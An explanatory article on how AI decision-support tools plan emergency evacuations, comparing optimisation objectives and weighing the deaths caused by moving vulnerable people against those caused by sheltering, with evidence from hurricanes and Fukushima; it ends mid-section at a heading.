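# What an AI-planned emergency evacuation should optimise for, and who decides

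## How evacuations are planned and what the software now does

An emergency evacuation moves people out of an area threatened by a hazard, such as a wildfire, a flood or a chemical leak, and keeps them away until the danger has passed. Engineers have modelled evacuations on computers since the late 1970s, first for single buildings and later for cities and whole regions. They ran these models long before any emergency, mostly to learn how long it would take to get everyone out. Companies now also sell systems that run during an emergency and recommend which neighbourhoods should leave, in what order and by which roads. These systems are *decision support*, meaning that a person must approve each recommended action before it takes effect.

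Wildfire evacuations are hard to plan because there is so little time. In The Spokesman-Review's *Faster, fiercer wildfires are testing evacuation plans*, Alan Murray, who directs the Wildfire Resilience Initiative at the University of California, Santa Barbara, contrasts wildfires with hurricanes. Most American disaster plans assume a slow-arriving event like a hurricane, in which a whole region evacuates, but a wildfire needs a plan for each neighbourhood. Researchers at the same university count 2.5 million people in small US towns with a high wildfire risk and few ways out.

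### One wildfire, from first smoke to return

Suppose a fire starts in dry grass below a hillside town where most streets lead to a single road out. Responsibilities vary by state and county, but the usual American pattern is roughly as follows.

Planners first need a forecast of the fire. On a large incident, a fire behaviour analyst uses wind, slope and vegetation to estimate where the flames will be in one hour and in six. Software already does much of this step. Image-recognition programs detect smoke in camera and satellite pictures, and spread models simulate many ways the fire could grow.

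The forecast then goes onto a map of *evacuation zones*, which are areas whose residents officials warn or order to leave together. Fire, police and emergency-management staff usually draw the zones well before any fire, so that during a fire they can name a zone instead of describing its boundaries.

The *incident commander*, the official in charge of the response on the ground, usually decides which zones should leave, though someone else may hold the legal power to order people out. An *evacuation warning* means that people should prepare to leave and vulnerable people should go, while an *evacuation order* means that everyone in the zone should leave now. Some agencies also set a *trigger point* in advance, a condition such as the fire crossing a certain ridge, that leads to an evacuation order for a zone without further debate.

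If all zones are evacuated at once, all the cars meet on the same road, so the commander may stagger the orders. Planners judge a sequence of orders partly by its *clearance time*, the time from the first order until the last evacuee is out. According to The Spokesman-Review, a 2025 study for Berkeley, California, put the clearance time at up to four hours for the more than 20,000 people in the city's hills. A fire can arrive sooner than that, so planners also count the people who would be *exposed*, meaning still inside a zone when the hazard reaches it. Commanders have traditionally worked out the sequence from experience, a map and radio reports, but the newest software can do this step.

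Police and highway officers close some roads, direct traffic at junctions and sometimes switch inbound lanes to outbound traffic. They can use traffic models to predict where queues will form. A route planner would ideally reach the *system optimum*, the assignment of routes that gives the lowest total travel time for everyone. Drivers who each choose the fastest route for themselves tend towards a *user equilibrium*, in which no driver could get out faster by changing route while the others kept theirs. How closely real traffic matches the plan depends on the *compliance rate*, the share of people who follow an order or route instruction.

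Some residents cannot drive. US emergency managers use the term *access and functional needs* to cover disability, age, language, lack of a car and anything else that calls for extra help. The Berkeley study estimated that a big fire would require 262 buses, 48 wheelchair-accessible vans and 66 ambulances for older and infirm residents. Those vehicles would have to enter the area while other residents were trying to leave.

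Emergency-management or sheriff's staff normally send the public alert by phone, siren, broadcast and website, and officers knock on doors. Language models can now draft and translate the text, but fixed rules still govern its delivery in most products. Faster alerts do not help much if residents ignore them, and Murray describes people in Santa Barbara County who have had so many warnings that they dismiss the next one.

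County staff and charities then run the shelters. In *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), officials from large cities said that opening shelters can take hundreds of staff and often depends on decisions about when to evacuate. Finally, fire crews and utilities check that an area is safe, police lift the roadblocks, and residents go home, sometimes zone by zone. At this stage, software mainly helps by finding damaged buildings in aerial pictures and checking vehicles at access points.

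*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the US market for the research organisation RAND, found that artificial intelligence is used mainly for detection, hazard modelling, message drafting, route optimisation and traffic analysis. People or simple rules still generally issue the orders, deliver the alerts and move the residents.

### Four kinds of program

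"AI" in this market covers at least four kinds of program, and a buyer needs to know which one is producing the advice.

An optimiser searches through possible plans for the best one. Its designers must give it an *objective*, the quantity to make as small or as large as possible. They usually add *constraints*, conditions that every plan must meet however good it is on the objective, for instance that no route may cross the forecast fire. They may also set *weights*, numbers that fix how much one aim or group counts against another. A simple evacuation optimiser might solve

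$$\min_{x \in X} \; \sum_i w_i \, E_i(x)$$

where $x$ is a plan, $X$ is the set of plans that meet the constraints, $E_i(x)$ is the number of people exposed in zone $i$ under that plan, and $w_i$ is the weight on that zone. If all the weights equal one, the program looks for the plan that leaves the fewest people exposed in total.

Unlike an optimiser, a simulation starts with a plan that the user supplies. It estimates which junctions would jam, when each zone would empty, and who would still be on the road when the fire arrived. Some simulations follow every car, while others treat traffic as a flow, which takes less computation but gives less detail. Simulations do not rank plans, so someone has to compare the results, and that person needs a standard for comparing them just as an optimiser does.

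A learned model uses patterns in past data to make predictions, such as how many households will leave within half an hour of an order or how fast traffic will move on a smoky road. Designers train it to make accurate predictions, which is a different goal from getting people out safely. Its predictions are also only as good as the data it learned from, and few towns have had enough fires to provide much.

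Language models have so far been used mostly to draft, translate and summarise text. Researchers at the University of Florida, Johns Hopkins University and the University of Utah now have a grant of nearly $1.2 million from the National Science Foundation to build simulated residents and officials out of them, according to the University of Florida's *Multi-university AI research may revolutionize wildfire evacuation*. The researchers start from the Protective Action Decision Model, a psychological account of how people respond to warnings, and have begun to train a model on survey answers to see how well it predicts who leaves. Xilei Zhao, who leads the project, wants emergency managers to use the tool mainly while planning, to test where to draw zones, where to issue orders first and how to word the messages. Only preliminary results are out. Jensen and colleagues still list whether language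 models can support emergency-management tasks effectively at all as an open research question.

A full system may use a learned model to predict departures, a simulation to estimate the resulting traffic, an optimiser to compare evacuation sequences, and a language model to write the alert for the chosen sequence. An error in the predicted departures would then affect every later step without making the alert read any less smoothly.

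### Genasys Protect and Ladris Prime

Genasys Protect, made by the California company Genasys, handles evacuation zones and alerts. The company and a county divide the territory into named zones in advance. In Kern County, California, the project took nearly two years, according to Genasys' *A New Evacuation Management Tool Activated in Kern County*, and the county asks residents to look up their zone, write down its name and post it somewhere easy to find. According to Shasta County, the public map shows which zones are under a warning or an order during an emergency, along with road closures, shelters and collection points for evacuated animals. Police departments, local fire services and the state fire agency can all use the system there.

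Genasys also advertises a view that shows officials what each zone contains, including its population, buildings and traffic congestion, and it promises to shorten the time between recognising an incident and notifying the public. The product is widely used. Genasys (2024) said its zone tool covered 70 percent of California, the City of San Marcos' *Download Genasys emergency app for emergency information* (2026) recommended it to residents in April, and the PulsePoint Foundation (2026) began in August to pass on its alerts through an app with users in 5,775 communities. According to these accounts, the product mainly helps officials see zones and announce decisions about them, and the officials choose the zones themselves.

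Ladris Technologies, a San Francisco company, announced Ladris Prime on July 23, 2026 as a system that takes in live incident data and continuously calculates a recommended sequence of evacuation orders. According to Ladris (2026), an incident commander reviews and issues every action, and Prime does not act by itself or communicate directly with field units. A select group of government partners has it now, and the company plans a broader rollout for the 2027 fire season.

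Ladris also says it will use live incidents and feedback from these partners to refine Prime's models, and that calibration will continue through the 2026–2027 season. The first agencies are therefore receiving recommendations while Ladris is still adjusting the system, so they carry some of the risk of testing it. That may be unavoidable, since large fires are rare and hard to stage.

Everything in the last three paragraphs about what the products achieve comes from the companies, their partners or their customers. An independent test of Genasys' claim would compare notification times before and after a county adopted the system. A fair test of Prime would replay past fires and compare the recommended sequence with the one the commander chose. Jensen and colleagues report neither test. They list products from both companies, including a Genasys traffic tool that runs on Ladris technology,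 but they did not set out to evaluate any product, and they finished collecting data before Prime appeared. An agency may well have run its own tests without publishing them, but until someone publishes results, a buyer should treat the benefits as unverified claims.

### How many agencies use such tools

The RAND survey and Greenberg and Anderson's study are both part of the AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE) initiative. The Markle Foundation leads it with RAND and Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, and the partners released their reports on August 4, 2026 (Markle Foundation, 2026). The main report, *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (AIDE Initiative, 2026), describes a "clear adoption gap" between the tools on sale and those in use.

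Agencies can choose from many AI products that help them track an emergency, but far fewer that help them decide who should leave. Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies. They associate 516 of these with situational awareness (knowing what is happening), but only 59 with evacuation and transport and 37 with the decision to evacuate or shelter. A product can count in more than one group.

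Use lags well behind what the software can do. The best figures come from a 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory, which Jensen and colleagues analyse. Of the eight technologies in the survey, AI was the least available to emergency-management offices. Fewer than a quarter of local offices had access to any AI, compared with more than half of state offices, and only 3 percent of state offices shared AI resources with local or tribal ones. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. The figures cover all kinds of AI, so the share of offices with AI evacuation software must be smaller. They are also more than a year old, so access has probably grown since.

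Shortages of money and staff explain much of the gap. More than half of local agencies have one full-time employee or none, according to a figure Greenberg and Anderson take from the same laboratory. Jensen and colleagues identify practical obstacles: most products stop working when the internet connection fails, a real possibility in a wildfire, and 68 percent of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. An office with one employee would also struggle to question how a vendor's program ranks its plans.

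Greenberg and Anderson drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. Sophisticated AI was not widespread among them. The most common use was a language model for desk work such as research, note-taking, translation and drafting plans, sometimes through a personal account that the employer had not approved. The participants proposed 40 uses for AI, and the most popular was prediction to support decisions. Several hoped that software could link a written plan to live information and identify when to act. They also worried about accuracy and loss of oversight, and they wanted public officials to stay accountable for any decision based on an AI's output. What they want is close to what Ladris has started to sell, though 49 invited participants cannot represent the whole profession.

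### Why a recommendation needs an objective

Even a system that only recommends does not leave the hard choices to the commander, as an invented example shows. Two zones share one road, which carries 10 cars a minute. The upper zone has 200 cars and 50 minutes before the fire arrives. The lower zone has 400 cars and 45 minutes. Cars wait inside their own zone until the road has room, and the second zone starts as soon as the first is empty. The program only has to recommend which zone goes first.

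| | Upper zone first | Lower zone first |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance time | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Cars exposed | 150 | 100 |
| Largest share of any one zone exposed | 37.5% (lower) | 50% (upper) |

With the same map, forecast and traffic, the recommended sequence depends on the optimiser's objective. The two sequences score equally on clearance time. Minimising the number of exposed cars puts the lower zone first, while minimising the worst-off zone's share puts the upper zone first. The weights also affect the result. Under the formula above, the program would switch to the upper zone once a car there counted more than one and a half times as much as a car in the lower zone.

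Four aims are in play here, and they can pull against each other:

- **Speed** means getting everyone out in the least time.
- **Safety** means leaving as few people as possible in the fire's path. It can cost time, for example when the shortest road runs beside the flames and a longer one avoids them.
- **Fairness** concerns who bears the delay and the danger that remain.
- **Individual choice** is the freedom to pick a route, to leave before the order comes or to stay. If the upper zone's residents see smoke and drive off while the lower zone is still emptying, officers must either hold them back or accept that the planned sequence has gone.

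Ladris does not say in its announcement which quantity Prime's recommended sequence minimises. A commander with a minute to approve "lower zone first" would have good reason to want to know, because another defensible objective would have put the upper zone first using the same data.

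## Deciding whether moving people is safer than leaving them

A program that minimises the number of people exposed does not count deaths during the evacuation. If a nursing-home resident dies on the bus, the program records that resident as safely evacuated. The objective "get everyone out" has the same fault. Evacuations injure and kill people, especially old and ill people, and a planner who ignores those deaths will move some residents who would have been safer staying where they were.

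### The comparison for one group

Take a group of people who face roughly the same risks. Let $p$ be the chance that the hazard arrives, $s$ the risk of dying if they stay and it does arrive, and $m$ the risk of dying because of the move. Moving them is safer when

$$p \times s > m, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{m}{s}$$

The ratio $m/s$ is therefore a threshold for the forecast. The invented numbers below show how far apart two thresholds can be.

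| Group | $m$ | $s$ | Move them if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail residents | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Healthy adults | 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% |

Suppose the forecast puts $p$ at 5%. Of 1,000 frail residents, an average of 10 would die if they stayed and 20 if they moved. Of 100,000 healthy adults, an average of 250 would die if they stayed and 10 if they moved. The best plan is to leave the frail residents where they are and move the healthy adults. A single threshold of 0.2% would move the frail residents far too early, while a single threshold of 10% would keep the healthy adults at home far too long. A compromise of 3% would wrongly keep the healthy adults at home when $p$ is between 0.2% and 3%, and wrongly move the frail residents when it is between 3% and 10%.

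American practice seems to do the opposite, since an evacuation warning asks vulnerable people to leave before everyone else. It does so with good reason, because frail people need longer to get out, and a nursing home that waits until $p$ reaches 10% may no longer have time. "Vulnerable" also includes people without a car, for whom a bus ride is no more dangerous than for anyone else.

The formula also assumes that people who leave get clear of the hazard. If the hazard could reach them on the road, and their risk of death there would then be $r$, the condition becomes $p > m/(s-r)$. With $r$ at 10%, the threshold for the frail residents doubles to 20%. If the hazard would be as deadly on the road as in the building, leaving is not justified however likely the hazard is to arrive.

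Preparation can also lower the threshold. If a day spent finding beds, nurses and ambulances cut $m$ for the frail residents from 2% to 0.5%, their threshold would fall from 10% to 2.5%. So a planning system should compare at least three options for a nursing home: leaving now, preparing and then leaving, and staying.

### Hurricane Rita

More than two million people left the Houston area ahead of Hurricane Rita in September 2005, less than a month after Katrina flooded New Orleans. Many sat for hours in stationary traffic in severe heat. Near Dallas, a bus carrying evacuees from a care home caught fire, killing 23 people. Most of the roughly 100 Texas deaths usually linked to Rita are attributed to the evacuation rather than to wind or water.

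Those counts would put $m$ at about 0.005% for the average evacuee, half the figure invented above for healthy adults. The average is a poor guide to any particular person's risk, though, because nearly a quarter of the deaths happened on a single bus. The total is also uncertain. About 40 people in a population of two million Texans would die on an ordinary day, so some of the evacuees who collapsed in their cars would have died that week anyway. Investigators can confidently attribute the deaths on the bus to the evacuation, but not every heart attack in a traffic jam.

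The decision to evacuate looks worse in hindsight than it was, because officials could not have known that Rita would weaken and come ashore east of Houston. A direct hit might have killed many of those who stayed on the coast. But many of the people on the road lived where the storm surge could not have reached them, and even on the original forecast, leaving was likely to be more dangerous for them than staying.

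### Nursing homes in the path of a hurricane

Hurricane Katrina made American nursing homes more willing to evacuate. In the same storm-affected region, 30 homes evacuated before Katrina, 72 before Rita and 119 before Hurricane Gustav in 2008. Researchers could therefore compare residents who moved with those who stayed.

The largest comparison is *To evacuate or shelter in place* by Dosa, Hyer and colleagues (2012). They used Medicare claims to follow 36,389 long-stay residents exposed to Katrina, Rita, Gustav or Ike, and compared them with residents of the same homes over the same months in the two previous years. They found 277 extra deaths within 30 days and 579 within 90. These totals measure the storms' overall effect on residents, whether they stayed or left.

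Isolating the effect of evacuation is harder, because the homes that evacuate may be the ones in most danger or the ones with the sickest residents. Dosa and colleagues tried to remove this confounding with an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects residents' deaths only by influencing whether their home evacuates. They concluded that evacuation raised both deaths and hospital admissions. The abstract's wording for deaths, "from 2.7% to 5.3%", is ambiguous. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi* reads it as a rise from the lower figure to the higher one. But in testimony to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, the research team said that evacuation increased the probability of death at 90 days *by* 2.7 to 5.3 percent, which in context means percentage points.

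If $m$ is 2.7% to 5.3% and $s$ stays at the invented 20%, the threshold for a nursing home rises to between 13.5% and 26.5%. Even that may be too low, because the estimate of $m$ is the difference in mortality between leaving and staying, so storm deaths among residents who stayed have already lowered it. The Senate Special Committee on Aging heard that the figures include the deaths at St. Rita's and Lafon, two homes where many residents died after staying for Katrina.

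The main objection is that data cannot prove the instrument affects residents only through evacuation. If it also reflects, for instance, how hard the storm hit, then the storm caused some of the harm attributed to moving. The result is also an average over four hurricanes, so an administrator can't tell from it whether a particular home should evacuate for a particular storm.

Studies of narrower groups have similar findings but weaker comparisons. *The Effects of Evacuation on Nursing Home Residents With Dementia* (Brown, Dosa and colleagues, 2012) found that deaths among residents with severe dementia whose homes evacuated for Hurricane Gustav rose by 2.8 percent at 30 days and 3.9 percent at 90 days, relative to the two years before. Because those years were quiet, the comparison can't separate the effects of the journey from those of the hurricane. MacDonald (2024) found that among residents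 of Florida's assisted-living communities, who generally need less care, those who evacuated for Hurricane Irma in 2017 had a higher risk of emergency and nursing-home visits than those who stayed.

### Fukushima

On March 12, 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to shelter indoors or leave voluntarily. The nursing homes in Minamisoma, a city north of the plant, were in this outer ring. All of them evacuated their residents within about two weeks because of radiation fears and dwindling supplies of food, fuel and medicine.

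*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers 328 residents of five of these homes, 75 of whom died during a follow-up of roughly six to eleven months. The death rate was 2.68 times what it had been before the earthquake. At one home, where six of 87 residents died, the rate barely changed, while at two others it nearly quadrupled.

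The care residents received probably affected their death rates, but the distance they travelled made no measurable difference. Three of the homes sent their residents about 300 kilometres without government help, to places that had not prepared for them. The evacuees slept on simple floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. The home with the lowest death rate had suitable vehicles, government support and continuity of care, and it moved its residents only once. But it was a rehabilitation facility, so its residents may have been stronger to begin with, and another home with similar support had a high death rate.

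All five homes evacuated, so Nomura and colleagues could not separate the harm of moving from the harm of the disaster itself. A later paper, *Post-nuclear disaster evacuation and survival amongst elderly people in Fukushima* (Nomura, Blangiardo and colleagues, 2016), included homes that did not evacuate. It covered 1,215 residents admitted to seven facilities 20 to 40 kilometres from the plant. Living through the disaster had no clear effect on mortality. After adjustment for confounders, evacuated residents died at 1.82 times the rate of the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.22 to 2.70), and the first move from the original home carried 3.37 times the risk of staying. This is better evidence that the move itself did harm, but the homes that evacuated may also have lost more staff and supplies beforehand, and statistical adjustment can't fully correct for that.

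Hospital patients fared even worse. Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues (2026) report in *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after evacuation and 17 more within three months. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals near the Fukushima Daiichi* reports that 48 percent of evacuated patients had died within nine months of the earthquake. Many would have died without evacuation, so that share is not an estimate of $m$.

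#### Whether the radiation would have been worse

Judging the decision to evacuate requires comparing the risk of evacuation with the risk residents avoided by leaving. In *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher...*, Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) expressed both risks as days of life expectancy lost. They studied 191 residents and 184 staff of three Minamisoma nursing homes that evacuated, and used two homes in the neighbouring city of Soma that did not evacuate as a control.

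| Days of life lost, whole group | Residents | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| After the actual evacuation on March 22 | 11,000 | not observed |
| Radiation, if they had stayed until June 20 | 1.7 | 26 |
| Radiation, at a dose of 20 millisieverts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Radiation, at a dose of 100 millisieverts | 530 | 5,300 |

The evacuation shortened the residents' life expectancy by about 11,000 days in total, an average of about 58 days each. Judging by the control homes, about 880 of those days might be due to the shock of the disaster rather than the move. The radiation the residents avoided by leaving in March instead of June would have shortened their life expectancy by less than two days in total.

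Murakami and colleagues say they are not calling the homes' decision inappropriate. Nobody knew in March how much radiation would escape, so a fair test of the decision would use the doses people feared at the time. The last row of the table partly does this. Even if the managers had been certain of a dose of 100 millisieverts, at which international guidance almost always supports protective action, the residents would have lost about twenty times as much life by moving the way they did as by staying. Hindsight about the dose therefore can't explain the whole gap.

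A stronger objection is that staying put may not have been possible. The calculation assumes that somebody would have kept feeding and treating the residents, and nobody measured how another three months in Minamisoma would have affected them. The researchers also didn't estimate deaths from a slower, prepared evacuation in June, so they haven't shown that waiting would have been better. They did show how much could be gained by making the move less deadly.

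The staff further complicate the calculation. They were younger than the residents, so radiation threatened more of their remaining life, but the residents could stay only if staff stayed with them. Adding up everyone's days of life hides this conflict between the two groups' interests, which is partly a question of fairness.

#### The people who did not go home

Long-term relocation is a separate decision from emergency evacuation, and the evidence for it looks weaker. In *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2017) used the J-value, which balances the cost of a safety measure against the life expectancy it saves. They concluded that it did not support relocating any of the 160,000 people who moved away long-term after Fukushima, and that it justified relocating only 9 to 22 percent of the 335,000 who moved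 after Chernobyl.

According to South West Nuclear Hub's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*, about 85,000 of the 111,000 people the Japanese government moved had not returned after four and a half years. For Chernobyl, the article's method supported relocation only where staying would have shortened life expectancy by nine months or more.

The team answered critics of the analysis in *Reply to Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson on "J-value assessment of relocation measures"* (2018). One can accept the analysis's arithmetic and still object that people deciding whether to live on contaminated land have more at stake than money and life expectancy. The analysis also offers little guidance for the first days of an accident, when a reactor may still get worse. It does suggest that an evacuation plan should include a date for reconsidering whether people can go home,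 because an order that was right in the first week can do harm if it stays in place without review.

### Making it safer to stay

People can also die because they stay. Drowning was the most common cause of the 117 deaths analysed in *Deaths Associated with Hurricane Sandy* (Casey-Lockyer, Heick and colleagues, 2013), even though officials had ordered people out of New York City's coastal Zone A before the hurricane in 2012. At a nursing home in Hollywood Hills, Florida, 12 residents died after Hurricane Irma when the building, otherwise unaffected by the storm, lost power to its air conditioning. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that, among 54,095 Florida nursing-home residents, losing power raised the odds of death at both 7 and 30 days.

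These deaths are a reason to treat shelter as a safety measure and prepare it in advance. Florida now requires long-term care facilities to have backup power for cooling. In the formula, a generator lowers $s$, which raises the threshold for moving anyone. Ordinary buildings can help too. A speaker at the symposium that Matsumoto and colleagues describe estimated that staying indoors for two days after a nuclear release would cut a person's first-week dose to about 40 or 60 percent of the unsheltered dose, depending on which radioactive materials escaped.

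The example with two groups left out the workers that sheltering depends on. Nurses, pharmacists and delivery drivers are healthy adults with a low threshold for leaving. In Minamisoma the population fell from 67,044 to 7,107 by the eleventh day, and nearly 90 percent of people left even the zone where the instruction was to shelter, according to *Demographic transition and factors associated with remaining in place*. Matsumoto and colleagues report that hospitals under the same instruction ran short of staff and supplies, could not continue, and then had to evacuate in a hurry, which is the most dangerous way to do it.

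So the risk of staying depends partly on who else leaves. Suppose that, with most of the staff gone, 1.5% of the frail residents who stayed would die whether or not the hazard arrived. Moving them would then be safer when $p \times s + 1.5\% > m$, and the threshold for $p$ would fall from 10% to 2.5%. An optimiser that handles each group separately would not account for this, and would recommend evacuating the nurses but leaving the residents.

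### What a false alarm costs

A correct threshold produces many evacuations that turn out to be unnecessary. If officials moved the healthy adults as soon as $p$ passed 0.2%, no disaster would follow 499 out of 500 orders. For the frail residents, with a threshold of 10%, no disaster would follow nine out of ten. This happens because being caught is much worse than leaving for nothing, so it isn't evidence of bad forecasting.

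Each needless evacuation order still does harm. Some people die in the move, others lose wages, and buses, ambulances and shelter staff become unavailable for a second emergency. The greatest harm may come later, if people who left unnecessarily refuse to leave next time.

Suppose, in another invented example, that needlessly moving 10,000 healthy adults kills one of them on average ($m$ is 0.01%) and cuts compliance with the next order from 90% to 80%. A thousand more people then stay behind, and 50 of them die if the hazard arrives that time. If the chance of its arriving is 10%, the expected loss is five lives, five times the expected deaths from the move itself. Including that loss raises the threshold for these adults from 0.2% to about 1.2%.

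Whether compliance falls like this is uncertain. *Behavioral Fatigue*, a review of research on tiredness with safety measures, cites many reports of people who died in wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides because they had stopped responding after several false alarms. It suggests some of them may have been literally tired, since carrying out an evacuation plan is exhausting. Alan Murray's account of Santa Barbara residents who dismiss new warnings fits this pattern.

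Reports written after a disaster can't establish how much false alarms discourage people from leaving. Investigators ask why the people who died had stayed, and they hear less about neighbours who lived through the same false alarms and left anyway. People who have stayed through several threats may also have learned, correctly, that their house is fairly safe. A better test would compare places with similar hazards but different numbers of false alarms, and measure what share of residents left at the next evacuation order.

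Experiments with other kinds of warning have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews driving-simulator studies in which some researchers found that false alarms reduced drivers' compliance, while others found similar compliance whatever the false-alarm rate. The comparison with evacuation is loose, because a false alarm disrupts a driver much less than a family that has to spend two nights in a gymnasium.

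How officials describe the risk may matter as much as how often they are wrong. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, compliance falls most when people take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction that keeps failing, and openness about uncertainty can preserve trust. The same paper notes that the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in the Caribbean was later considered justified, even though the feared eruption never came. Failures to warn before other eruptions drew lasting criticism.

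For now, a planner should count some loss of future compliance as a harm of evacuating, and check whether the recommendation changes when that loss is set to zero. Sharply raising every threshold for ordering an evacuation to protect compliance would mean accepting a known danger to avoid one that nobody has measured well.

### What to put in the objective

The objective should count deaths wherever and whenever they happen. For a plan $x$, that means

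$$\min_{x \in X} \; \big[\, D_{\text{moving}}(x) + D_{\text{staying}}(x) + D_{\text{displacement}}(x) \,\big]$$

where each $D$ is an expected number of deaths. Moving covers crashes, heat, interrupted treatment and anyone the hazard catches on the road. Staying covers the hazard itself and the failure of power, supplies or care in a building that the hazard may never touch. Displacement covers people who die later because of where they have ended up or how long they have been away. The set $X$ must also include plans that leave some people in place, or the program will never recommend one. Serious injuries belong in the count as well, although the evidence on them is thinner.

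Displacement should have its own term because a system that stops counting deaths when people reach a shelter will miss many of them. In the four hurricanes that Dosa and colleagues studied, more than half of the extra deaths within 90 days came after the first month. Matsumoto and colleagues report that more than 30% of disaster-related deaths in Minamisoma came over six months after the earthquake. If later displacement killed another 1% of the frail residents in the invented example, their threshold would rise from 10% to 15%.

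Planners can't yet estimate any of these terms well. Counts of indirect deaths depend heavily on the method. After Irma, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 123 deaths in all of Florida, whereas *Association Between Exposure to Hurricane Irma and Mortality and Hospitalization* found 262 extra deaths within 30 days in nursing homes alone. In Japan, "disaster-related death" is a legal category. Matsumoto and colleagues explain that after a family applies, a local committee certifies the case without uniform standards and sometimes without a medical evaluation. Detailed data on such deaths after the nuclear accident have come from only one city.

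Shimada, Nomura and colleagues (2018), in *Balancing the risk of the evacuation and sheltering-in-place options*, noted that researchers had documented the harm of hasty evacuation well but had done little work on the health effects of sheltering. Evidence from hurricanes and a reactor accident also applies imperfectly to wildfire. A wildfire evacuation may last two days instead of two months, which should lower $m$, but a wooden building in the fire's path may offer almost no protection, which raises $s$. Because distance made no measurable difference at Fukushima, a short trip to a place that can't provide care might still be deadly.

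If $m$ is between 2.7% and 5.3%, and $s$ is between 10% and 40% depending on the building, the threshold for a nursing home could be as low as 7% or as high as 53%. A single figure from that range would overstate what is known. A program would be more useful if it showed the range and listed what would narrow it: whether the home has a working generator, how many nurses will stay, and whether another home has beds ready. The home's manager can answer those questions before the fire season starts.

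## Choosing a measure of speed

Ideally, the program would minimise expected deaths, but it can rarely estimate them for each of the thousands of plans it compares. Most evacuation planners use something easier to calculate, such as hours or vehicles, and assume that people who get out sooner are less likely to die. But "sooner" can be measured in several ways, and two plans that score the same on one measure can leave very different numbers of people in the fire's path.

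### How an optimiser represents an evacuation

An optimiser usually works on a simplified map, in which zones, junctions and safe places are points called nodes and the roads between them are links. Each link has a travel time and a capacity, which is the number of vehicles that can enter it per minute. The optimiser treats traffic as a flow along these links from the zones to the safe places.

To represent time, the program copies every node once for each time step. If the drive from junction J to junction K takes two minutes, it links J at minute 3 to K at minute 5, J at minute 4 to K at minute 6, and so on. A link from a zone at minute 3 to the same zone at minute 4 represents people waiting at home. Engineers call this a *time-expanded network*. The network grows quickly. A one-hour evacuation over 1,000 junctions, planned minute by minute, needs 61,000 nodes.

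Between the start and the finish, every plan must satisfy

$$0 \le x_{ab} \le u_{ab} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_a x_{ab} = \sum_c x_{bc}$$

where $x_{ab}$ is the number of vehicles on the link from $a$ to $b$, and $u_{ab}$ is that link's capacity. The inequality keeps each link within its capacity, and the equation makes every vehicle that enters a node leave it again.

A planner can fix the time available and calculate how many vehicles could get out, or fix the number of vehicles and find the shortest time they need. *A Faster Algorithm for Quickest Transshipments via an Extended Discrete Newton Method* (2021) calls these the maximum-flow and quickest-flow problems. *Evacuation Planning on Time-Expanded Networks with Integrated Wildfire Information* (Borgwardt, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) combines them. Its program finds the largest number of people who can escape within a short time,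 then adds a minute and recalculates, until everyone can escape or extra time no longer increases the number who can.

The program deletes each node in the road network from the minute the fire is forecast to reach it, and lowers the capacity of nearby roads. If the forecast worsens during the evacuation, the program plans again, treating the positions of drivers already on the road as new starting points.

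| Test | People | Time until all are out | Time to compute the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons, Colorado | 8,000 | 24 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Paradise, California | 1,500 | 54 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Alexandroupolis, Greece | 5,000 | 48 minutes | 108 seconds |

The Paradise and Alexandroupolis tests use the locations of deadly fires. They show that a program can plan quickly enough to be useful, but the evacuation times are not realistic estimates. The Paradise test moved 1,500 people, but about 26,000 lived there in 2018, when the Camp Fire killed 85 people in and around the town. In Lyons, evacuating 8,000 people in 24 minutes would mean moving 10,000 cars an hour at two people to a car, about what five full motorway lanes carry.

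The default rule for fire near a road is also too optimistic. The program models the fire as advancing one metre a minute and lowers a road's capacity only when the fire's distance in metres is less than the road's travel time in minutes. A road that takes two minutes to drive would keep its full capacity until the flames were two metres away. Users can import a better fire forecast, but they would need to change this rule too.

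### Four measures

Let $N_i$ be the number of vehicles in zone $i$ and $h_i$ the time the fire reaches it. Let $F_i(t)$ be the number of vehicles that have left the zone by time $t$. $N$ and $F(t)$, without the subscript, are the totals for all zones.

| Measure | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance time | Time until the last vehicle is out | The smallest $t$ with $F(t) = N$ |
| Average exit time | Mean time until a vehicle is out | $\frac{1}{N}\int_0^\infty [N - F(t)]\,dt$ |
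| Number out by a deadline $T$ | Vehicles that have left by then | $F(T)$ |
| Number exposed | Vehicles still in a zone when the fire reaches it | $\sum_i [N_i - F_i(h_i)]$ |

A planner would maximise the number of people out by the deadline and minimise the other three measures. Clearance time is so standard in network theory that *Faster Algorithms for Evacuation Problems in Networks with the Single Sink* (2023) defines "the evacuation problem" as finding the minimum clearance time.

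The number exposed depends on which zone each vehicle came from. The other three measures are calculated from the total $F(t)$ alone, so they don't reflect whether the vehicles in most danger left early.

### Two zones on one road

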